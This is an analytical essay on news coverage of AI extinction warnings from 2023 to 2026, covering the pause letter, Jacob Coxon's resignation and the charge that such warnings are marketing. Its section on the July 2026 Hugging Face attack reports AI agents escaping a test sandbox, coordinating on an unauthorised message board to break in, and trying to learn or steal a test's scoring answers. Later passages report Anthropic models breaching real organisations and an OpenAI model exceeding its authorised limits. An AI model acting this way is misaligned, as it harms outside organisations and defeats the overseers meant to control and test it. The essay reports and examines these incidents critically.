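Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a Time article on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", a prediction he and Nate Soares later expanded into a book. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction, and people in the briefing room laughed.

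Hinton left Google and told the New York Times on 1 May that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In the interview he also worried about fake pictures and text, and about jobs. Headlines concentrated on the worst case. One, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, had the "Godfather of AI" warning that AI "could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, correcting the impression that he had left to criticise the company.

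On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the group's director, said he had kept it short because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. That letter would have held up their companies' work for six months. The new statement committed them to nothing, since it did not give a probability, describe how the disaster might happen or call on anyone to stop anything. LeCun again declined to sign and said that most AI researchers reacted to such prophecies by putting their faces in their hands.

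Within days the story of the drone that killed its operator spread worldwide. A few days later, an adviser to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that within two years AI systems might have the power to cause a great many deaths. Nerlich describes a cartoon in which a man in a pub takes this warning about what AI might be able to do as a forecast. He turns it into "AI could kill humans within two years" and is pleased that he can stop worrying about climate change.

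These months fit the first half of Downs's second stage very well and the second half badly. Most of the enthusiasm was for the technology. Bill Gates, for example, wrote in March that the age of AI had begun. People who wanted regulation were hopeful too, and Nerlich wrote in June that the race for it was on. But few of the people who warned about AI claimed to know how to solve the problem. The trigger was also unlike Downs's example, the American riots of 1965 to 1967, in which people were hurt. The public discovered AI risk through a popular product and a series of documents.

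### The coverage as a hype cycle

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Columbia Journalism Review that news about a new technology usually develops in three phases. Coverage begins with the maker's promises, then splits between the extremes of approaching apocalypse and utopia. After a few months, reporters turn to what the technology actually does, and the cycle cools. Simon's cycle therefore ends in better reporting rather than the boredom that ends Downs's.

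The third phase was slow to arrive. Six months after its launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much airtime as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. Burrell suggested that journalists gave it so much attention partly because it could affect their own work. Paris Martineau, a reporter at the technology site The Information, blamed shrinking newsrooms and the hunt for web traffic, which push editors to cover a big story from every angle, including the sensational ones. In a Fox News poll that April, about half of the voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT. Many of them may have first learned about the subject from a headline.

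A longer study of the period, *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕* (Bareis, 2026), treats the warnings as one part of the hype. Jascha Bareis, of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, read 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, along with company websites and public statements by well-known technology figures, and found four building blocks of the hype.

| Building block | What it means | An example |
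|---|---|---|
| Strategic ignorance | Companies present a program that predicts words as a source of knowledge | ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything" when the program could not look anything up |
| The weird and eerie | Journalists and users panic over uncanny behaviour | Roose's transcript of the Bing chatbot |
| The battle | Newspapers stage a contest between technology giants | The headline "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever" |
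| Crossing the line of the normal | Prominent people promise either an apocalypse or a kind of salvation | The pause letter, and Altman's remark that the benefits could be "so unbelievably good" that he struggled to imagine them |

The third block is the clearest case of journalists adding their own framing. Bareis found that the newspaper used battle language more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai even told Roose that talk of a "race" and of "being first" sometimes concerned him.

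Bareis chose the 86 articles by hand from several hundred search results and interpreted them without counting themes, so the study shows that these themes were present but not how common they were. His definition of hype includes the word "implausible", so by putting the extinction warnings in the fourth block he assumes, without testing this, that they go beyond the evidence. He advises critics to question whether people who spread hype have the right to speak, and not to argue with them about plausibility, because any argument draws more attention to the hype. A reader who followed that advice would have no way to find out that a warning was correct.

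Bareis also writes that the letters pushed aside the risk of misinformation. This describes the pause letter poorly, since its first question was about propaganda. It fits the May statement better, and that was the one politicians took up. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement's phrase about the risk of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament.

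### The counter-reaction

In Downs's model, opposition builds as people learn what sacrifices a solution would require. In 2023 it appeared almost at once. On 31 March, nine days after the date on the pause letter, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. They had written the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. Gebru had lost her job at Google in the dispute over the paper. The pause letter cited it in the first footnote as evidence of the risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence", although the four had warned in the paper against seeing such intelligence in these programs.

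The four agreed with parts of the letter, including that people need ways to tell synthetic media from real media. But they wrote that fearmongering and hype overshadowed such proposals, and that the harms of AI come from what companies do now, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for the results. Their reply focused on who is responsible and did not address whether a more capable system could escape control.

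In June 2023 Nature took a similar position in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that talk of doom helped technology companies, encouraged a race between nations and let a small, uniform group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. Most of these points concern the effects of the warnings. The editorial was still significant because scientists look to Nature, among other places, to see which questions their profession takes seriously.

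The accusation against the companies soon became known as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. On 16 May Altman had proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can. In a June essay the investor Marc Andreessen compared the alliance of sincere campaigners and self-interested companies to the one between Baptists and bootleggers under Prohibition. In October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut out open research.

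A California bill, SB 1047, partly tested that theory. As Bareis recounts, the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Large companies lobbied against it, though they should have welcomed it if they simply wanted safety law as a barrier against rivals. They may still have wanted different rules, or only mild ones. Opponents said the bill would slow innovation and punish people who publish their models openly, and Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic speaker of the House, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

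SB 1047 is a good example of the third stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when people realise what they would have to give up to solve a problem. A six-month pause or a licence seemed easy to accept while nobody had to draft it. The bill's text made clear who would bear the burden, including some investors and researchers with influence in the governor's own party.

### From safety to opportunity

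Official language had changed by the time governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had called its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. The French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI in France. US Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". The American government had also adopted a complaint that critics made in 2023. Vance said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

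The change followed political and commercial events, not new evidence against the warnings. Two weeks earlier, a panel of about a hundred experts under Bengio had published a report for the summit that recorded the same wide disagreement about loss of control as before. But Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day. Also in January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower price, which made any slowdown look like a greater competitive disadvantage.

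The Pew Research Center's surveys do not show the public boredom that Downs would have expected to come first. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and it was still 51 per cent a year later. But concern about AI in daily life differs from fear of extinction, and people can be concerned about something they seldom think about. No one has measured month by month how much news coverage the extinction warnings received after May 2023. The evidence for a decline in attention is good for politicians' speeches but weak elsewhere.

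Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review studies that test Downs's model against other issues. One test helps to explain the turn in Paris. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) counted 2,071 times between 1933 and 1982 that the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. They found peaks of activity in almost every policy area, but distinguished the slow cycles that Downs described from those that begin with a crisis, such as a war, or a change in political priorities. Their example of changed priorities is the contrast between Presidents Carter and Reagan on the environment. The events of early 2025 look more like a change in political priorities than a loss of public interest.

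Peters and Hogwood also confirmed Downs's claim that an issue does not sink back to where it started. In the five areas they could compare, the government was on average 66 per cent more active after the peak decade than before it. Their data are grouped by decade and cannot show a burst of a few months, but the same thing happened on a small scale with AI. The safety institutes that governments set up around the Bletchley summit lasted longer than the enthusiasm for it, although Britain changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name within days of the Paris meeting.

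## The alarm of September 2026

Nineteen months after the Paris summit, newspapers were again asking whether AI could end humanity. A researcher's resignation on 8 September 2026 set off the coverage, but the coverage drew much of its force from a break-in two months earlier.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, intruders attacked Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models and tools. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own AI agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. Agents are programs that work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision, and OpenAI had been testing how well these ones could hack, in an environment they should not have been able to leave. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly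 Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

At first the incident sounded fairly small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes it as the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a sandbox, or sealed test environment. On 26 August METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a fuller account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to this account, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The two descriptions are compatible, since one model can run as many agents at once. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

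Critics objected to reports that the AI had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. Its staff could have stopped the agents at any time if they had been watching. A column in TechCentral.ie said that people had presented an imitation of thought, combined with very poor security, as a mob of malign intelligences. Brigitte Nerlich complained to Ball that an outside report commissioned by OpenAI described the agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters", as if they were a company's staff, and said little about the norms and ethics of OpenAI itself.

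These objections are right about who was responsible, but poor security explains only how the agents got out. METR's most worrying finding was that hundreds of them worked together on something nobody had asked for. Such incidents were not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

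Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and they asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Unlike the pause letter of 2023, which had mostly asked other people to stop work, this one came from people whose own work would slow down. It attracted far less public attention than a single resignation did in September.

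### The resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September, California time, he announced in a thread on X that he had left Anthropic. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), the thread had seven posts, and the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. He had evidently prepared the announcement with the newspaper, as people making public statements often do.

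NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reprinted most of the thread. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He doubted that the industry was on course to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, not fake.

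The most widely shared sentence was about other people's opinions. Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Anyone could check this by asking the developers and executives, and some of them responded the same night without waiting for a reporter to ask.

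Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In a further reply quoted by NDTV, he said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence created by AI systems improving themselves.

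Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, posted five points in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers continue despite the danger partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He said they can nudge an AI system towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it, and that their plan, if they have one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. He also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, though he offered no figures. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

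Fortune (2026) noted that until then, most public criticism from departing researchers had been about OpenAI, while Anthropic had a reputation for caution. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport wrote that he had heard former employees make such claims before and that the replies shocked him more than the resignation.

The opening post had more than 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and 169 million by 13 September, by paddo's count. Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about six million. Also on 9 September, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could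 then die.

### What the interviewers asked

Television interviewers asked Coxon how extinction would happen, but they accepted answers with little substance. When CNN asked him, he told viewers to consider the Hugging Face attack. Ball thought the interviewer should then have asked whether Coxon had anything more to offer, since anyone who had read the news could have given the same answer.

On other programmes Coxon mentioned hacking, persuasion and biological weapons, and asked viewers to imagine a million drones activating at once. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) collects these answers, along with his remark to MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. The answers list weapons but don't explain why an AI system would turn them on everyone or why people could not stop it in time, which are the third and fourth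 steps of the core argument. An interviewer who knew those steps could have asked about them.

Coxon also told CNN's Anderson Cooper that "right now there's no risk of extinction," according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said the worst that current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Hubinger had said much the same, but headlines such as NDTV's omitted this qualification.

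Written coverage did somewhat better. Axios listed the ways researchers fear AI could lead to disaster, through both misuse and loss of control. Goedecke asked on his blog why nobody would simply turn the machines off, and discussed the researchers' answers.

Geoffrey Hinton's support for Hubinger's estimate left the presenter of *Newsnight* almost speechless. Senator Bernie Sanders, also on *Newsnight*, said that a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves gave such warnings. He had a point about listening, but experts disagree with one another, and his remark doesn't help viewers choose between Hinton and Yann LeCun.

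### Amodei's essay and the politicians

Anthropic officially responded that it built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. A columnist at TechCentral.ie was not reassured, because the company had reportedly refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with nearly the same title as the employees' letter, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI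 reported.

The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed with him. Paddo compared the thread with the essay and concluded that the two men agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had also objected to a private company taking such a gamble on everyone's behalf. Two of the three parts of Amodei's plan depend on other companies and governments, and until they act, Anthropic still chooses its own speed.

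The TechCentral.ie columnist saw a similar gap between what people said and what they did across the industry. A couple of weeks earlier, Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of chip maker Nvidia had attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where the American government urged other countries to regulate AI as little as possible. The columnist pointed out that the companies could have both things they wanted if governments coordinated on minimal oversight.

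In 2023, people in the White House briefing room laughed when a reporter asked about extinction. This time Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, Lichtenberg reports, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. President Donald Trump said "I don't have any" when asked whether he had any concerns about AI.

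### What the outlets got wrong

Several of the first reports were careful. Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, placed the resignation among concerns that people inside and outside the industry had already raised. Other outlets made mistakes about the thread that rereading it would have prevented.

Some of the worst errors in the coverage concern dates. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, producing a forecast that neither man had made. Even Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which quoted the posts accurately, opened by saying that all three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade". *For 10 years I’ve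 listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), published in the same newspaper as the pension article, attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon.

The table also includes Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* and the headline on a commentary by Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

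| Outlet or writer | What readers were told | What the people involved said |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV | Coxon left Anthropic "after a three-year stint" | He spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together, about four months of it at Anthropic |
| The Irish Times | An Anthropic "whistleblower" gave a chance above 10 per cent that everyone dies before the next World Cup | Hubinger, who still works there, gave that figure for the next decade |
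| O'Connell | Coxon put the probability at about 10 per cent, and Amodei agreed with this | Coxon's thread gave no figure; Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed |
| Novara Media | "Could Kill Us All Within a Decade", in quotation marks; one mention of "Coxton" | Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" |
| Hindustan Times | Anthropic "wants to be the first to build an uncontrollable" AI system | Coxon wrote that Anthropic felt it had to be first because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly |
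| Forlini | Coxon "claims AI could kill us all by 2030" | He wrote that the people building AI believe this |

The last of these is the least serious, because Coxon clearly shares the fear. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But the headline presents a report about what many people in the industry believe as one man's prediction, which is much easier to dismiss.

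### What Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon, who had worked at both companies, told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time", and that they thought the next year or two would decide humanity's fate. His work on pretraining gave him some knowledge of how fast the models were improving, but he was not an alignment researcher.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was concerned about what would happen as the pressure grew. Although he also said that neither company was acting responsibly, he seems to have meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. Accounts of how long he worked at Anthropic differ. Coxon said four months, while paddo repeats a Daily Caller report that he joined in July.

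Reporters who wanted a whistleblower were disappointed. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that public fear without specifics would lead to terrible policy. Forlini, who quotes both, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Their complaint is reasonable if Coxon was alleging negligence. It is weaker against his claim about what his colleagues believed, because several of them confirmed it publicly under their own names.

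Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in raising the company's value. That partly addresses the suspicion that the posts were advertising, at least in his case.

Hubinger, who runs the Anthropic team whose job is to solve alignment, wrote in his post that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. That was more useful information than the percentage or the deadline, because he is an authority on it, whatever one thinks of his forecast. A reporter could have asked what a plan would have to include, what Anthropic would do if it had none when it needed one, and who would decide.

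### Complaints about the press from several sides

Critics who agreed on little else thought the press had done badly. Bode, who blames corporate media for protecting the rich, complained that the New York Times had presented Coxon as a rebel whose act would "change everything", and that nobody had asked Coxon about his politics. On Fox News, Coxon had praised Trump as a possible dealmaker with China and agreed with him that people had exaggerated the dangers of global warming. Bode thought this showed Coxon was an unreliable narrator. Coxon's remarks are a fair reason to doubt his judgement about the climate, but they are irrelevant to whether Hubinger's team has a plan.

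The Fox News commentary came from the other side of politics and was no less critical. It said the journalists covering the story had little idea how serious the threat was, and asked how reporters who usually cover politics or war were supposed to know when the technologists themselves could not agree. It did not accuse most of the media of joining the doomsayers, but said the volume of coverage had fed the sense of an approaching crisis.

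Linehan (2026) wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Ball objected in Prospect that, despite so many columns about Coxon and Hubinger, hardly anyone had examined where their claims came from. He wrote that reporters put critics of the industry in a "sceptics box", if they included them at all.

Gary Marcus criticised both the alarm and its dismissal. In a passage that Talking Points Memo quotes, he wrote that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but had given a "disconcerting (and plausible)" first-hand view of how two leading companies think. The Talking Points Memo writer added that many critics on the left had dismissed the warning reflexively. The writer thought extinction was an unhelpful way to look at AI, even if the risk was real, because people cannot picture it well enough to judge it. He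 suggested thinking instead about a rogue system that took over the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locked everyone out. Engineers can estimate how likely that is and take steps against it.

The newsletter Big Technology complained that the only two opinions getting through were that AI had a good chance of killing everyone and that such warnings were marketing. It accepted neither, holding that the fears were sincere and the risk was impossible to quantify.

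The case for giving the story so much attention does not depend on the forecasts being right. Axios had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. It argued that it would be "reckless not to take them seriously", since they see models that the public has not seen, but admitted in the same article that readers had no way to validate such vague warnings. The warnings are a weak basis for believing in extinction by 2030, especially as researchers in this small community influence one another, but a much better basis for reporting what these people believe. If the head of safety at an aircraft maker said publicly that the next model might kill everyone on board, and that the company did not yet know how to prevent it, editors would report the warning without waiting for proof.

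### Why this warning spread further than those of 2023

The warning was old. O'Connell had heard it from a fringe group in San Francisco, London and Oxford more than ten years earlier, while researching a book. Lichtenberg counts the episode as at least the fifth prominent departure or mass statement over safety since Hinton left Google in 2023. AI warnings had already reached the mainstream in the spring of that year, when more than 30,000 people signed the pause letter and Hinton was in headlines around the world. Forlini overlooks this in suggesting that the 2026 warning may be the first to have truly done so.

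The biggest change since 2023 was in the evidence. The press had then reported on a chatbot that told a columnist it loved him and a drone attack that never took place. In 2026 it had a real break-in to report, with a named victim and published investigations. The break-in shows that current AI systems can do serious damage together without instructions. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence will arrive within a few years, which is the part of Coxon's warning that Marcus doubted.

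The executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement made no commitments and criticised nobody, whereas Hubinger and Marks were current employees describing a failing at their own company. Paddo thinks this explains the size of the audience, because a resignation is one person's claim until people still at the company confirm it.

Lichtenberg offers another explanation, which has nothing to do with AI research. Americans had turned against data centres, and because they were already angry with the industry, they were more willing to believe the worst of it. Polls in February and March 2026 found a majority opposed to data centres for the first time. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices.

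He also suggests that the story may have spread partly because people were already repeating it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are no reason to trust Coxon more or less than Leike. The timing fits this account fairly well. Downs expected a dramatic event to start a public alarm, but the event happened in July, and the larger public reaction came eight weeks later, when somebody described it in a sentence that people could repeat.

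### After September

The published counts of AI news stop in 2024, so only the dates of individual articles can show how this coverage rose and fell. The Irish Times still ran columns about the alarm on 19, 21 and 22 September. On 24 September Bode was already writing about the "tail end of the news cycle". He concluded that "nothing changed", since Congress had passed no law and no company had slowed down.

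Within days, OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept within the limits of what it was authorised to do. These results seem a likelier cause of the decision than the public alarm, but the decision still counts against the idea that all the talk of caution was empty.

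By the end of the year AI risk was in the news again, this time over fears that AI could break the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes a Guardian report in late November that AI companies were holding back a discovery that could disrupt a cornerstone of security for banks and governments within months. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency". The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, then said that recent AI developments, which companies had disclosed to it privately, posed a significant threat to information security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company and others urged organisations to switch to stronger forms of encryption.

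This alarm differed from September's in ways that several critics had asked for: it concerned a specific danger that experts outside the AI companies could examine and organisations could act on. The columnist had written sceptically about AI for four years and had seen no convincing evidence that a superintelligence would wipe out life on earth. When one executive told organisations not to ignore the advice on encryption, the columnist replied that he would not ignore it.

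## The charge that warnings are marketing

Jacob Coxon wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt," evidently expecting people to call his warning an advertisement. A month later, Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. He reasoned that companies with record valuations need to sell record-breaking power, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. On this reasoning, buyers will assume that such a system can also handle routine tasks such as answering email.

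### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, described the pattern in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. He used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. When a start-up announces that its product will transform society, a critic may ask how terrible the transformation will be instead of whether the product works. One of Vinsel's examples was the fear that Facebook can steer people's minds, which takes the company's promises to advertisers at face value.

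Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists for getting grants and readers by writing about frightening technologies. A Vice podcast with him later applied the idea to AI, on the premise that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". This is a different accusation, because a company that exaggerates the danger of its own product must have something to gain, while a critic who repeats a sales pitch may simply be gullible.

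People who call a warning "criti-hype" also assume that the seller's claims about the product are false, which is often what they want to prove. If the product can do what the seller claims, a critic is right to believe those claims. Someone therefore has to examine the product before anyone can call a warning criti-hype.

### Four accusations

People who call the warnings marketing may mean any of four things, and each should leave different evidence.

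| Accusation | What one would expect if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product's power | They accompany launches and dwell on what the product can do | The company admits unflattering failures or holds back a product it could sell |
| Warnings attract investors | They cluster before funding rounds, and investors pay more because of them | The same people gave them before there was a company to invest in |
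| Warnings bring rules that shut out rivals | Companies ask for licences and other burdens that only large firms can afford | They support rules that exempt small firms, or oppose rules altogether |
| Warnings make careers | Speakers gain jobs, book deals and fame, and give up little | They give up money, or speak while their employer can still punish them |

The accusations also fit different people. A researcher who resigns, for instance, has little use for a licensing law.

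### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version for the time being. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

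OpenAI wrote of its decision, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also said that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. Getting a good sample took a few tries.

Many researchers were scornful. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, academics who worked on language usually said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that the only reason for secrecy was to get media attention. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results.

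Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, thought his colleagues were wrong to be unimpressed. Lay people he had spoken to were stunned by the model. But he could not decide whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that another team could train a copy for $50,000 to $100,000, so secrecy would give everyone a few months to prepare. But it would not stop a foreign government from spreading propaganda, and it would keep the model away from small groups that might build defences.

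By August several teams had copied GPT-2, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). One of the people who recreated the model, Vanya Cohen, had only recently finished a master's degree. He argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in steps and the full one in November, then reported what it and its partners had found. People surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while adding that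 it could not know of every threat.

When nothing bad follows a warning, the warning may have been false or the precaution may have worked. The precaution probably doesn't explain the lack of harm here, because the copies meant that anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could have had one by August. OpenAI overestimated GPT-2, which was probably too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist. But OpenAI's list of misuses turned out to be good, since fraudsters took up language models a few years later, once the models wrote better.

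The episode is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives. The company had no product to sell in February 2019, but it needed money. It created a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed practice in handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating the examples. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival institute that had also released a model in stages, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Both could be right, since a laboratory can believe in a precaution and also welcome the publicity.

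### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Clark and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to a small group of vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

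The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recognised the pattern in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. She recalled that OpenAI had eventually distributed GPT-2 "and nothing happened" except that people became more curious about the company. She also explained how a warning could work as advertising. Studies going back to the 1940s show that an argument is more likely to persuade educated or sceptical people if the speaker admits its weaknesses, because candour builds trust. Olson noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, but she conceded that it was difficult to tell how far the company was scaremongering "with no insight into the model itself".

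The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did have access, and it tested Mythos Preview that month. The model succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute also gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

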